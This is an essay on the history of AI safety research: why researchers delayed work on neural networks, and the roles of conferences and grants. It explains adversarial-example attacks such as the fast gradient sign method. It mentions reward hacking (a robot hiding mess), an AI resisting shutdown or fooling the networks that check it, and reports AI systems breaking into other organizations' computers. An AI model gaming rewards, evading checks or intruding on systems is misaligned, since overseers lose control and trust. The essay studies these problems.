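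The supply of computer chips was the most plausible limit. But investors have since put enormous sums into chips and data centres, and Ngo cites an estimate that AI investment accounted for 39% of US real GDP growth in the first nine months of 2025. Some safety researchers, including Christiano, now take seriously the possibility that AI will improve its own software very quickly without more hardware. Ngo doesn't expect this, but points out that anyone who does can't also rely on a hardware shortage to slow AI down. He recalls that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended rapid progress as a way to reduce the overhang. Ngo later heard that Altman planned to raise money for new chip factories. Those plans are a good reason to doubt Altman's sincerity, but they don't refute his argument.

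Nobody can observe what would have happened without ChatGPT. A boom that began later might have been even more abrupt, as Christiano feared. But his argument depends on early spending using up most of the room for later spending, and there has been little sign of that so far.

### Whether the worry caused the delay

The history of RLHF suggests the worry was at least partly sound. It supports the point about customers and money much better than it supports Soares's point about understanding, because OpenAI didn't need to know what was happening inside its models to train them with human feedback.

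To avoid deep learning in 2013 for fear of speeding up AI, a researcher would have had to foresee something like ChatGPT, which came out in 2022, and to think that her own experiments could make a difference. It would have been odd to worry that a team as small as MIRI's, with a few graphics cards and almost no experience of training networks, would noticeably speed up deep learning.

People who hold back for this reason may not tell anyone, so the early record could be misleading. In a comment on *What just happened?*, a member of a research group in Prague described one such case. In early 2023 the group worked out that language models were limited by having no space to write down intermediate steps, and it decided not to publish the idea. The group got almost no credit for the idea and had trouble keeping staff and raising money. Ngo credits a researcher known as Janus with discovering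 that models do better when prompted to reason step by step, more than a year before such prompting became common. He understands that she kept fairly quiet about it for fear of speeding up AI.

These people already knew enough about language models to have something worth hiding. Most safety researchers in 2013 had no comparable knowledge of neural networks, so fear could have affected them mainly by discouraging them from learning about the field. It may have discouraged a few, but MIRI's arguments from those years suggest other reasons.

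Christiano's recollections also count against fear as an important cause. He first wrote about training AI on human judgements in 2015. Until 2017, he says, most of the machine learning researchers he talked to, and many of the safety researchers, weren't interested in the problems with this approach because they thought getting enough judgements from people would be too expensive to be practical.

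## Could it have been done cheaply? Adversarial examples and fairness as comparisons

By 2013, small groups of researchers outside AI safety were studying how neural networks fail, and some of their experiments would have run on a laptop. Lack of computing power therefore can't be the whole reason AI safety researchers did so little with networks. These groups are less useful for choosing between the other explanations, because they differed from MIRI and FHI in many ways besides their beliefs about AI.

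The best comparisons are with people who study adversarial examples and people who study whether automated decisions are fair.

### How adversarial examples work

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine learning system get it wrong, usually by a change too small for a person to notice. In a talk to alignment researchers, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the computer security specialist Nicholas Carlini showed a photograph of a tabby cat that a leading network recognized with 88% confidence. After slight changes to the pixels, it still looked like the same cat, but the network classified it as guacamole with 99% confidence.

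Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, discovered the problem in deep networks. They took an image x and a wrong label l, and looked for the smallest change r that would make the network f give that label:

minimize ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1

This is too hard to solve exactly, so they used a standard optimization routine to find an approximate solution. They tested it on small networks that read handwritten digits, on AlexNet, and on a network with about a billion weights, and it worked on every image they tried. They got AlexNet to label a random selection of photographs "ostrich".

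Random changes fool networks much less effectively than chosen ones. When the researchers added so much random noise to some digits that people could hardly read them, about half of the answers were still correct. Changes about a sixteenth as large, but chosen to cause errors, made one small network get every digit wrong. The weakness was evidently not an accident of one training run, because many of the altered images also fooled networks that the researchers had trained separately, even on different data. For example, digits altered to fool one small network caused another to make mistakes 20% of the time, while somewhat larger random changes caused none.

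A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, published a much faster method, the fast gradient sign method:

η = ε × sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here η is the change to the image, and J is the error that a network with weights θ makes on image x when the correct label is y. The gradient, ∇ₓJ, has one number for each pixel, which is how quickly the error grows as that pixel gets brighter. The method keeps only the sign of each number and changes every pixel by the same small amount, ε. Training uses almost the same calculation, but it changes the weights to reduce the error, while an attacker changes the image to increase it.

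Suppose an image has three pixels, with brightnesses of 0.50, 0.20 and 0.70, and the gradient is (0.8, −0.3, 0.02). If ε is 0.1, the method brightens the first and third pixels by 0.1 and darkens the second by 0.1. The new image is (0.60, 0.10, 0.80).

Goodfellow and colleagues explained why such small changes are enough with some simple algebra. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. If there are n pixels, the weights have an average size of m, and every pixel moves by ε in the most harmful direction, the total shifts by ε × m × n. The handwritten digits in these experiments had 784 pixels. With invented values of 0.1 for ε and 0.05 for m, the shift is:

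0.1 × 0.05 × 784 ≈ 3.9

Suppose the classifier has to tell a 7 from a 3, and a total of +2 means it is 88% confident that the digit is a 7. The attack lowers the total to −1.9, and the classifier's confidence in a 7 falls to 13%. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, and if the weights were all of similar size, the total would typically shift by only about 0.14. Deep networks aren't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that designers keep them nearly linear to make them easier to train, and that this is close enough for the same attack to work.

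The table shows how often the attack succeeded. Maxout is a type of neural network, and CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour pictures.

| System | Size of change (ε) | Error rate on altered images | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, digits | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network, digits | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Maxout network, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

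A change of 0.25 is a quarter of the way from black to white, but the digits are almost pure black and white, so people can still read them.

Goodfellow and colleagues also included altered digits in the training, which cut a maxout network's error rate on such digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. When the network was wrong, its average confidence was still 81.4%. Training on random noise hardly helped.

### What the experiments cost

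One of the digit networks that Szegedy and colleagues used had 784 inputs, two layers of 100 units and 10 outputs:

784 × 100 + 100 × 100 + 100 × 10 = 89,400 weights

Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per image. A hundred passes through the standard set of 60,000 digit images, which anyone could download free, would need about 3.2 × 10^12 operations. A laptop doing 10 billion operations a second would finish in a little over five minutes. Attacking the trained network takes much less computation than training it.

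Photographs needed more equipment, but two consumer graphics cards were enough to train AlexNet, and from 2014 a researcher could download a similar network already trained. If each card cost $500 and the rest of the computer $1,000, the equipment would have cost $2,000. Three months of a researcher's time would have added about $7,500 at the low non-profit salary that Farquhar's figures imply, or $75,000 at his estimate for a company. The total, mostly salary, would have been between $9,500 and $77,000, or 1% to 8% of what the field spent on technical research in 2014.

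The first experimenters also had expertise that was hard to buy. Szegedy and his six co-authors, including AlexNet co-creator Ilya Sutskever, came from Google, Facebook, New York University and the University of Montreal. The 2014 paper had three authors, all at Google. The comparison therefore rules out hardware prices as an obstacle, but not a lack of expertise.

A lack of know-how is only a partial excuse, because researchers had studied the same weakness for years without neural networks. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the subject to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes to a spam email could get it past a linear filter and leave the message readable. Spammers were already doing this by misspelling suspicious words and adding innocent ones. By 2007 the subject had its own workshop at a leading machine learning conference. Anyone who could follow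 the algebra of a linear classifier could have contributed, including MIRI's mathematicians.

### How quickly the subject filled up

Researchers wrote little about adversarial examples in deep networks at first, and then a great deal. Biggio and Roli counted more than 150 papers in the two years before their review. Nicholas Carlini's reading list (2018) linked to more than 1,000 when he updated it in November 2019. Akhtar, Mian and colleagues (2021), in *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, reported over 3,000 since their previous survey, which covered work up to early 2018. Waseda University's *New pages* continues Carlini's full list, which he stopped updating in September 2025.

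| Date | Papers | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | over 150 | The previous two years |
| November 2019 | over 1,000 | Carlini's list |
| August 2021 | over 3,000 | Since early 2018 |
| September 2025 | 13,697 | Carlini's list at its last update |
| September 2026 | 16,503 | The same list plus 2,806 papers from Waseda's continuation |

The counts use different methods, and a program chooses Waseda University's additions, so the table gives only a rough idea of the growth.

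The growth of research on adversarial examples partly supports MIRI's argument that other people would study neural networks anyway. If a safety researcher had avoided the subject in 2014 because they expected it to become crowded, they would have been right within about four years. But it wasn't crowded yet in 2014, and a small group could still have influenced which questions everyone else worked on.

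The later record also suggests that starting early would not have solved much. In his talk, Carlini said that the field had written more than 9,000 papers in ten years but made very limited progress. He demonstrated this on a defence from a top security conference. The protected network correctly classified 92% of ordinary images, but only about 5% of altered images after he changed one character in the attack's code. *Position* (2025), a paper on attacks against language models, argues that the newer problems are even harder to define, solve and evaluate.

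### Fairness research

Fairness research, which studies whether automated decisions treat people unjustly, is a less obvious example of early work on deep learning because it began with theory. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) proposed that a system should treat similar people similarly. Two people's chances of each outcome should differ no more than the people do, as measured for the task. The paper drew on philosophy and economics and appeared in 2012 at a conference on theoretical computer science. Its condition applies to any classifier, neural network or not, much as MIRI's argument about off switches applies to any agent.

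Fairness research on neural networks came later. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026), a paper on fairness criteria, cites a method that Harrison Edwards and Amos Storkey presented at a deep learning conference in 2016. They trained one network to summarize data about people so that a second network, trained to predict a sensitive trait from the summary, would do so poorly. Someone may well have combined fairness and neural networks earlier. But if 2016 is about right, fairness researchers took roughly as long after AlexNet to work on neural networks as AI safety researchers took to produce "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", even though fairness researchers did not picture AI as a utility maximizer.

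That is some evidence against the framing explanation, but it isn't very strong, because fairness researchers had less reason to take up deep learning quickly. Many of the systems they worried about were simple statistical models, whereas safety researchers expected to be dealing with general AI, and deep learning was the most promising technique for building it.

The best-known fairness study of image recognition needed access to products more than computing power. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) examined commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph and compared their accuracy across genders and skin types. They didn't have to train a network or look inside one. They also found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one standard collection of test photographs and 86.2% of another.

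Such a collection can hide a serious failure. Suppose a product is right about 99% of lighter-skinned people but only 70% of darker-skinned people. These accuracies are invented, but with the second collection's proportions, the overall score would be:

0.862 × 0.99 + 0.138 × 0.70 ≈ 0.95

A buyer who saw only the 95% figure would not know that the product made mistakes 30 times as often for one group as for the other. A small team can find this out with suitable photographs, careful labelling and permission to use the product. But nobody could have tested a general AI this way in 2013, because no company was selling one.

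### The three communities compared

The table describes each group at the time it was first deciding what to study. It simplifies a good deal, especially for fairness, which drew people from many disciplines.

| | Adversarial examples | Fairness | AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discipline | Machine learning and computer security | Theoretical computer science, then machine learning | Mathematics and philosophy |
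| Typical employer | Technology companies and universities | Universities and company research laboratories | MIRI and FHI |
| Doctoral students | Could work under ordinary computer science supervisors | Could do the same | Had almost no supervisors before about 2016 |
| Funding | Mostly ordinary research budgets | Mostly ordinary research budgets | Mostly donations, under $2 million in 2014 |
| Standing among peers | High | Respectable, with its own conference by 2018 | Low among machine learning researchers |
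| Computing power needed | A laptop for digits, graphics cards for photographs | Very little | None for theory, little for simple experiments |
| Ready-made benchmarks | Digits, CIFAR-10 and large photograph collections | Some, but often unrepresentative | None for its main questions |
| Belief about future AI | Not needed for the work | Not needed for the work | General AI, often pictured as a maximizer |

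The comparison is fairly clear only for computing power. The early digit experiments needed no more of it than MIRI already had, so hardware costs can't be why MIRI avoided them.

The groups also differ in nearly everything else in the table. The people who discovered adversarial examples in deep networks had the right training, colleagues who could help them, employers who paid for such work and benchmarks to test it on. They also had no theory of future AI to distract them. Any of these advantages could explain why they were first, and a researcher who had all of them hardly needed a special reason to study neural networks.

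Fairness researchers resemble AI safety researchers more closely in some ways, since they also began with abstract definitions and a moral concern. But they had respectable academic posts, and Richard Zemel, one of Dwork's co-authors, was a neural network researcher. They had better access to know-how than MIRI did, yet they don't seem to have moved to neural networks much sooner. This makes it less likely that know-how alone determined the timing.

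### Existing errors and future agents

A defender of the early safety researchers can reply that the comparison is unfair. Szegedy and colleagues studied mistakes that existing networks made, and Buolamwini and Gebru studied products already in use. Safety researchers worried about agents that didn't exist yet, such as ones that resist being switched off.

In Carlini's field, adversarial examples, the goal is easy to state: the network should give the altered image its original label. Researchers can measure failure automatically, and the method that trains a network can also find its weaknesses. Carlini said in his talk that he could check a new defence in two days. Alignment researchers have no formula for measuring failure, even for a goal that sounds simple, such as never telling anyone how to build a bomb. In 2013 they also had no system to test.

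The reply is convincing for shutdown and deception, but less so for whether a system has learned what its designers meant. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that classifiers with excellent test results were "not learning the true underlying concepts that determine the correct output label". Safety researchers had a very similar worry that an AI could behave well in every test and still pursue the wrong goal. Digit networks couldn't have settled that question, but researchers could use them to study how good test results can mislead, with little computing power.

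Security researchers had also found a way to prepare for threats that hadn't appeared yet. Biggio and Roli recommend that designers describe a hypothetical attacker's goal, knowledge and abilities, then simulate the attack on their actual system before releasing it.

Adversarial examples were relevant to maximizers too. Two months before Szegedy's paper appeared, Yudkowsky told Amodei that he could accept an opaque visual network inside a friendly AI if it only supplied information. If an AI searches for the plan that a network rates highest, it may find one that fools the network instead of one that is good. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the safety organization FAR.AI, makes this point more generally. It argues that most alignment schemes implicitly depend on helper systems to train or check the main one.

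Someone who thought of AI as a powerful maximizer therefore had good reason to find the 2013 paper interesting. They could also have taken it as further proof that neural networks were too unreliable to build on, and gone back to looking for a different design.

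## Did contact change the research? Meetings, grants and papers from 2015 to 2017

AI safety researchers and machine learning researchers began to meet in large groups in January 2015, and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" appeared a year and a half later. This timing is roughly what one would expect if isolation and ridicule had caused the delay. But AlphaGo, OpenAI and a lot of new money arrived in the same period, so the dates alone can't show that the meetings mattered. It also helps to know who did the new work and when they first heard the arguments for it.

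### The meetings and the money

| Date | Event | Organizer | Who took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Conference in Puerto Rico and an open letter | Future of Life Institute | Several dozen people from AI research, AI safety and technology companies |
| 2015 | Grant competition | Future of Life Institute | 37 funded projects |
| June 2016 | "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" | – | Six authors |
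| June 2016 | Workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning | Jacob Steinhardt | Machine learning researchers |
| August 2016 | MIRI's first workshop on machine learning | MIRI | 11 people |
| 2016 | Center for Human-Compatible AI opens at Berkeley | Stuart Russell | Academics and their students |
| January 2017 | Conference at Asilomar, California | Future of Life Institute | More than 100 people |

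At the Puerto Rico conference, Yudkowsky, Soares and Bostrom spent a few days with Russell, DeepMind's founders, Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever. The accompanying open letter called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and didn't mention extinction. Thousands of people signed it, including Yann LeCun. The letter was mild enough that someone who built spam filters could have sincerely signed it, so a signature is weak evidence of what anyone went on to study.

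The grants asked more of people. The round came to about $7 million, about a sixth of it from Open Philanthropy.

The Asilomar participants agreed on 23 principles for AI research, some of them about superintelligence. The conference is good evidence of how respectable the subject had become, but it took place half a year after "Concrete Problems" and can't have caused anything that happened in 2016.

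### What the grants achieved

The fullest assessment of the round is Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017). It relies on the impressions of two staff members, Daniel Dewey and Howie Lempel, after the projects had run for a year and a half. Dewey had helped to run the competition, and the institute's staff read the text before publication, so the assessment isn't an independent audit.

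| Projects | Number | Open Philanthropy's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Particularly likely to help the field grow | 4 | Dewey's favourites |
| Other promising projects | 9 | Unlikely to have happened without the round |
| Policy and strategy | 6 | Some would probably have happened anyway |
| People and groups in effective altruism | 8 | Somewhat likely to have done similar work anyway |
| The Center for Applied Rationality and its summer programme | 2 | Probably valuable |

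These groups account for 29 of the 37 projects if none of them overlap. Open Philanthropy had low confidence in many of these judgements because it hadn't studied the projects in depth. I think the money led to perhaps a dozen new and promising projects, but the review doesn't show how many of those used neural networks, because Open Philanthropy didn't sort projects by method and left most of them unnamed to protect people's reputations.

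Open Philanthropy had also become more worried about researchers relabeling their existing work as AI safety without changing it. The small grants made this tempting. Many projects ran for three years on about $60,000 a year, which was less than Open Philanthropy expected one graduate student to cost. A professor can't build a new research group on that, but she can easily find a student whose current project sounds relevant.

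The Future of Life Institute credited the round with 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees had organized or only taken part in. Riedel and Deibel would have excluded from their bibliography any of those papers that researchers would have written anyway. For any such paper, contact mainly changed how researchers described their work.

The review does contain some of the information needed for a better test. Dario Amodei joined the panel that judged the proposals and argued for advancing 11 of them to the second round. Ten advanced, and Open Philanthropy believed that they probably would not have done so without him. Four of the ten won grants, the panel turned down four, and the other two were either turned down or withdrawn.

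Amodei liked the proposals from all four winners and all four known losers, and all eight had nearly been eliminated earlier. If the winners later did much more safety research than the losers, the grants probably contributed. Eight proposals is a very small sample, and the panel presumably rejected the weaker ones, but this comparison would still be more informative than the order of events.

Some of the round's effects may have come through government agencies. An official at the US National Science Foundation contacted Russell, partly because of the open letter, and Russell argued for similar language in one of the foundation's calls for proposals. Open Philanthropy also suspected, without specific evidence, a connection with a military research programme on "explainable artificial intelligence". If the connection was real, the publicity around the round may have led to more work on neural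 networks than the 37 grants did.

Lempel thought that taking part had been worth the money. He was less sure it had been worth his time.

### The five problems in "Concrete Problems"

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is about accidents, meaning unintended harmful behaviour caused by a system's poor design. It uses the example of an office-cleaning robot and suggests experiments for each problem that researchers could run immediately.

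| Problem | How the robot might go wrong | A suggested experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | It knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room | Have an agent move a block past a lot of vases without telling it to avoid them |
| Reward hacking | It gets a reward for seeing no mess, so it covers the mess up | Let an agent distort its own perceptions and see whether it does so to get more reward |
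| Scalable oversight | It can't ask its owner about every stray object, and throws away a phone | Show an agent its reward for only a small share of its attempts |
| Safe exploration | It experiments with mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical socket | Build simulated worlds with dangers that catch careless explorers |
| Distributional shift | It learned to clean offices, and its habits are dangerous in a factory | Check whether a speech recognizer can tell that it is unsure about noisy recordings |

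The first problem shows how the authors worked. Suppose the robot has to carry a box across a room. It gets 10 points if it goes straight through the vase and 8 if it goes around, because going around is slower. A designer who forgot about the vase will end up with a broken one. She could try to prevent this, and every other kind of damage, by making the robot pay for any change to its surroundings:

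score = points for the task − λ × amount of change

Suppose moving the box counts as 1 unit of change, breaking the vase adds 3 more, and doing nothing scores 0. These numbers are invented.

| Price of change (λ) | Straight through | Around the vase | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 7.5 | Breaks the vase |
| 1 | 6 | 7 | Goes around |
| 10 | −30 | −2 | Nothing |

The penalty works only if λ is neither too low nor too high. The designer also has to decide what counts as change, which is harder. MIRI's researchers had run into a similar difficulty when they tried to choose the right value for being switched off, but a doctoral student could put this version of the problem into a simulator and train a network on it.

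The wording also suited machine learning researchers because they already talked about reward functions, exploration and distributional shift. They didn't have to believe anything about superintelligence to find the problems interesting. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" states that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios" to discuss accidents productively.

At least one reader understood *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* to be about safety problems that AI was already causing. In a 2021 blog post with the same title, a blogger who had just read several books about the long-term dangers of AI, including Bostrom's, welcomed the paper for addressing this other kind of problem. A student who feared ridicule could therefore work on the agenda without ever mentioning human extinction to her supervisor.

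"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" still treated AI as a maximizer. At least four of its five problems are naturally about an agent that tries to get as much reward as it can. This is a difficulty for the framing explanation, because the best-known early agenda for safety research on machine learning used much the same picture of AI that had supposedly kept researchers away from the field. A defender of the explanation could reply that the picture had changed in an important way, since the paper's agents learn by trial and error and MIRI's usually didn't.

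### Who was already interested

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had six authors, three of whom had been in contact with MIRI long before the Puerto Rico conference. Amodei and Steinhardt had taken part in the October 2013 meeting about MIRI's plans. Richard Ngo recounts in *What just happened?* that Paul Christiano had been active on LessWrong since 2010. Christiano had also been attending MIRI's workshops since 2012. The other three authors were Chris Olah, John Schulman and Dan Mané.

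The history of the institutions is similar. The large meetings didn't introduce Russell, Nick Hay or Shane Legg to AI safety. Russell and Hay were already working on it in 2014, before Russell founded the Berkeley centre, and Legg had been commenting on LessWrong years before DeepMind had a safety team.

Contact was not enough by itself either. Amodei and Steinhardt published "Concrete Problems" more than two and a half years after the 2013 conversation. By then Amodei, Olah and Mané were at Google Brain and Schulman was at OpenAI. Their colleagues trained networks every day, and their employers let them publish on safety. Early conversations may have given some of them the questions, but their jobs made it much easier to turn those questions into machine learning research.

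The meetings could still have mattered by making the subject respectable. Amodei's work on the grant panel may also have drawn him further into AI safety, though Open Philanthropy wasn't confident of this. The grants paid for Steinhardt's 2016 safety workshop at one of the main machine learning conferences. Open Philanthropy thought the workshop had helped build the field.

The new agenda drew Schulman, for example, partly into safety work. Ngo describes him as mainly a reinforcement learning researcher who was sympathetic enough to safety to co-write the paper. Schulman and Steinhardt later worked with Nicholas Carlini, a specialist in adversarial examples, on another list of safety problems for machine learning researchers.

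Sutskever's case is more puzzling. He had co-created AlexNet, and in 2015 he went to Puerto Rico and helped to found OpenAI, but he didn't turn to alignment research until years later. In *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*, Ngo gives his impression that one of the main causes of this turn was a talk at OpenAI by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, which led Sutskever to take situational awareness seriously.

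That is a clear case of contact changing what somebody worked on. It also suggests that a talk about models colleagues are already building can change someone's research in a way that a conference about future models can't. Sutskever may have forgotten most of what he heard in Puerto Rico, or it may have prepared him for Cotra's talk. Ngo's recollection isn't enough to tell which.

According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, many of today's most prominent researchers say Yudkowsky's writings, including his Harry Potter story, helped them decide to join the field. Ngo thinks the story attracted more people who could reason clearly about AI than any attempt to reach the famous and powerful.

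Machine learning researchers as a group changed their minds slowly. More than a year after the open letter, most of those who answered the 2016 survey still thought the problem less valuable to work on than other problems. The AI researcher David Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics had dismissed alignment as "very fringe".

### AlphaGo, OpenAI and the calendar

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, three months before "Concrete Problems" came out. Anyone who had doubted that neural networks would lead to powerful agents now had a reason to reconsider, whether or not they had been to a conference. AlphaGo's win could explain the paper about as well as the Puerto Rico conference could.

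AlphaGo can't explain the applicants' interest in the grant competition, which took place in the first half of 2015, before DeepMind had announced the program. Money is the obvious other reason, but the organizers offered money and contact together, so the competition doesn't show how much each contributed.

OpenAI also complicates the inference, because it may not be a separate cause from the outreach. The new laboratory could hire safety researchers and give them computers, but Ngo regards its foundation in December 2015 as Musk's and Sam Altman's response to worries about advanced AI. When Altman first proposed the company to Musk, he wrote that people almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google got there first. If Ngo is right, the effort to spread concern about AI helped to create OpenAI, and was partly responsible for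 its effect on safety research. Ngo considers OpenAI close to the opposite of what the early safety researchers wanted, and would also attribute much of its harm to that effort.

Christiano's essays, which anyone could read without attending a meeting, may also have changed the research. *What just happened?* dates the turn towards practical experiments to around the time when OpenAI was founded and Open Philanthropy became active, and treats "Concrete Problems" as one early step. Ngo thinks the main intellectual influence was Christiano's long series of public essays arguing for a new approach to alignment. Amodei was still new to the field and published little about his views.

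I think contact with machine learning researchers shortened the delay, but mostly through a few long-standing relationships, and only once the people involved had jobs where they could use what they had learned. The evidence that the large conferences mattered is much weaker. Without the conferences, something like "Concrete Problems" would probably still have appeared within a year or two.

### What the outreach cost

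Ngo accepts that safety researchers won over part of the machine learning community, but thinks they gave up too much to do it. In his view, they lost time and clarity in translating their ideas. He also complains in *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* that the translations often achieved little, because even machine learning researchers who accepted one of the ideas usually struggled to work out what it implied for their other beliefs. He blames Open Philanthropy, several other groups and his younger self for pushing so hard for this kind of engagement.

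One of his examples is Sutskever's own research. Sutskever and his colleagues at OpenAI trained a strong model on a weaker model's answers to see whether it would outperform the weaker one. The experiment was meant to imitate a future in which people supervise an AI more capable than they are. Ngo, who worked at OpenAI then, thought the project unpromising from the start because it stayed within the concepts of machine learning. A commenter remembered it as a deliberate attempt to describe alignment in a way that let machine learning researchers contribute, and agreed that the attempt hadn't worked out.

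Ngo would have preferred to protect new safety ideas from machine learning researchers until the ideas were stronger. He calls them "butterfly ideas" because people can crush them by handling them too early.

Following this advice would have made the delay longer. In 2015 nearly everyone who could train a neural network belonged to the machine learning community, and MIRI's staff had almost no such experience. Safety researchers could have kept their ideas to themselves and learned to train networks on their own, but they had already had three years since AlexNet to do that. Advocates of pragmatic AI safety made the related argument in 2022 that researchers who need to solve a problem have to work with whichever method turns out to succeed, even if it isn't their favourite.

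Some people worried less about the concepts than about how the field was recruiting. In a debate over Steinhardt's essays for machine learning researchers, one participant was terrified of persuading people with arguments that didn't track the truth. The participant thought that anyone who joined for a bad reason was unlikely to do useful research. "Concrete Problems" is open to a version of this complaint, because the good reasons it gave for working on accidents weren't the reasons several of its authors cared about the subject.

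*Publish or perish*, an essay, urges safety researchers to make their work legible to academics. A commenter on it said that academic careers bring bad habits, such as chasing fashionable topics, making results sound more original than they are, and splitting them into too many papers. The commenter still strongly endorsed some communication with machine learning researchers.

The other side's best evidence is the research itself. One reader of Ngo's series replied that work on the internals of neural networks had become surprisingly good in the past two or three years, and that events had vindicated Amodei and Christiano more than anyone else. Ngo found it bizarre to praise technical safety after AI systems had broken into other organizations' computers on their own initiative. When the reader listed the research that seemed most real to her, Ngo noticed that most of it was theory and that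 none of it required hands-on work with language models. Her list supports Ngo's case, but she was describing what she had learned so far, not surveying the field.

The list of five problems also partly supports Ngo. He credits the early online community with the insight that a trained system can have goals other than the score it was trained on. None of the five problems is quite about that. The closest is distributional shift, which covers a robot whose bad habits lead to mistakes in a factory, but not one that may be successfully pursuing its own goals. Researchers who learned about safety from "Concrete Problems" would have had to find the idea somewhere else. But the idea had been available to safety researchers for years, and they hadn't run any experiments on it either.

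*Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a reply to Ngo, quotes his warning that safety researchers are now giving up clarity about politics in the same way, by conforming to the people they want to influence. There is some evidence that the earlier trade of clarity for influence had the effect he describes. *Prosaic AI alignment* (Morgan S, 2026) calls "Concrete Problems" and Christiano's 2016 essay foundational texts of an increasingly empirical field, and says their approach became more or less the standard way of thinking "even if people forgot the original arguments".

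## What researchers did once money, machines and engineers arrived

Between 2016 and 2020 MIRI became much richer, several theorists moved to companies with plenty of computing power, and a new centre opened at Berkeley with machine learning professors on its staff. If these researchers had avoided neural networks because they lacked resources, they should have started working on them during this period.

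### MIRI's machine learning agenda

MIRI announced a research programme on machine learning in May 2016, a month before "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" came out. MIRI (2016) gave recent progress in deep learning as the reason, since fairly simple methods were proving powerful and general. Jessica Taylor, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch, who made up half of the research team, were to spend at least a year studying what would follow if similar techniques led to general AI. A participant in the discussion of *MIRI update and fundraising case* explained that the agenda was meant for a fairly pessimistic scenario, in which little time was left and AI rested on nothing more principled than deep learning.

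In July the three of them and Yudkowsky published the full agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor et al., 2016), which described eight problems. Most of the examples in the table come from the May announcement.

| Problem | What the system should do |
|---|---|
| Inductive ambiguity identification | Notice when its training examples don't settle a new case, and ask a person |
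| Robust human imitation | Imitate a person at a complex task, such as answering questions |
| Informed oversight | Help a person judge its work, for instance by reporting whether it plagiarized a story |
| Generalizable environmental goals | Put a strawberry in the room, not trick its own sensors into detecting one |
| Conservative concepts | Make ordinary burritos, not tiny ones that barely count |
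| Impact measures | Build a house without tearing down the neighbours' houses for materials |
| Mild optimization | Stop when it has done the job well enough |
| Averting instrumental incentives | Have no reason to prevent people from switching it off |

Taylor and colleagues illustrated the first problem with a well-known parable in which the US Army trained a network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network did suspiciously well because it had learned to measure brightness. All the Soviet tanks had been photographed on sunny days and all the American ones on cloudy days. The rules "Soviet tank" and "bright picture" both fitted every training photograph, but they give different answers for a Soviet tank on a cloudy day. A system that kept both rules could have a person label one such photograph, then drop the rule that got it wrong.

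Existing methods already did something like this, but only under assumptions that Taylor and colleagues considered far too strong. A real system has many more than two possible rules, and the Soviets might start disguising their tanks once they heard about the classifier. Taylor and colleagues also wanted much better guarantees, such as no significant mistakes at all after a certain point. One existing technique gives a set of possible answers that includes the right one about 95% of the time. A system that made 1,000 critical decisions a day would still miss the right answer about 50 times:

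1,000 × 0.05 = 50

MIRI's machine learning agenda overlapped with "Concrete Problems", and Taylor and colleagues cited the 2014 paper on adversarial examples as evidence that neural networks are overconfident. But they were less interested in current systems, and they planned mostly theoretical work rather than experiments.

### Why the agenda lapsed

In August 2016 Soares named five people who would work on the AAMLS agenda over the coming months, and MIRI (2016) expected modest progress from them. By June 2017 Taylor had stopped working on it and had explained why in a personal statement, *Why I am not currently working on the AAMLS agenda* (listed in Bensinger, 2017, *June 2017 Newsletter*).

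Her main explanation was that the problems were very hard. She had picked them because they seemed important and plausibly solvable, but she had no strong intuitions about how to solve them. Researchers did have such intuitions about the problems in agent foundations, and had made more progress on them. She had developed concrete ideas on only one part of the agenda, ambiguity identification, and in retrospect it looked like a dead end.

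Taylor also strongly preferred theory to experiment, and these problems didn't suit pure theory. In the strawberry problem, for example, it is hard to state precisely what needs to be proved. She officially led the agenda but kept finding other work more worthwhile, including logical induction in autumn 2016. She thought this had mostly been the right decision, though it made the official story "somewhat misleading".

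Taylor didn't mention a lack of money or computers. She was the only person at MIRI whom Open Philanthropy had credited with hands-on machine learning experience, so a lack of skill is a poor explanation of her choice. That lack may still explain why nobody else took the problems in a more practical direction.

MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) compares the progress its researchers had expected with the progress they thought they had made, on a scale from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable"). The machine learning agenda mainly covered the last two categories in the table.

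| Area | Expected for 2016 | Achieved in 2016 | Expected for 2017 | Achieved in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and related problems | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Decision theory | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Trusting a smarter successor | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Tolerating errors in a system's goals | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Specifying the right goals | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

MIRI was assessing its own work, and the last two categories had also been part of its older agenda. Still, a research director looking at these figures in early 2017 would have had a good reason to move people back to theory. By March 2018, MIRI planned to put any progress on the machine learning agenda that had little connection with agent foundations in a category called "other".

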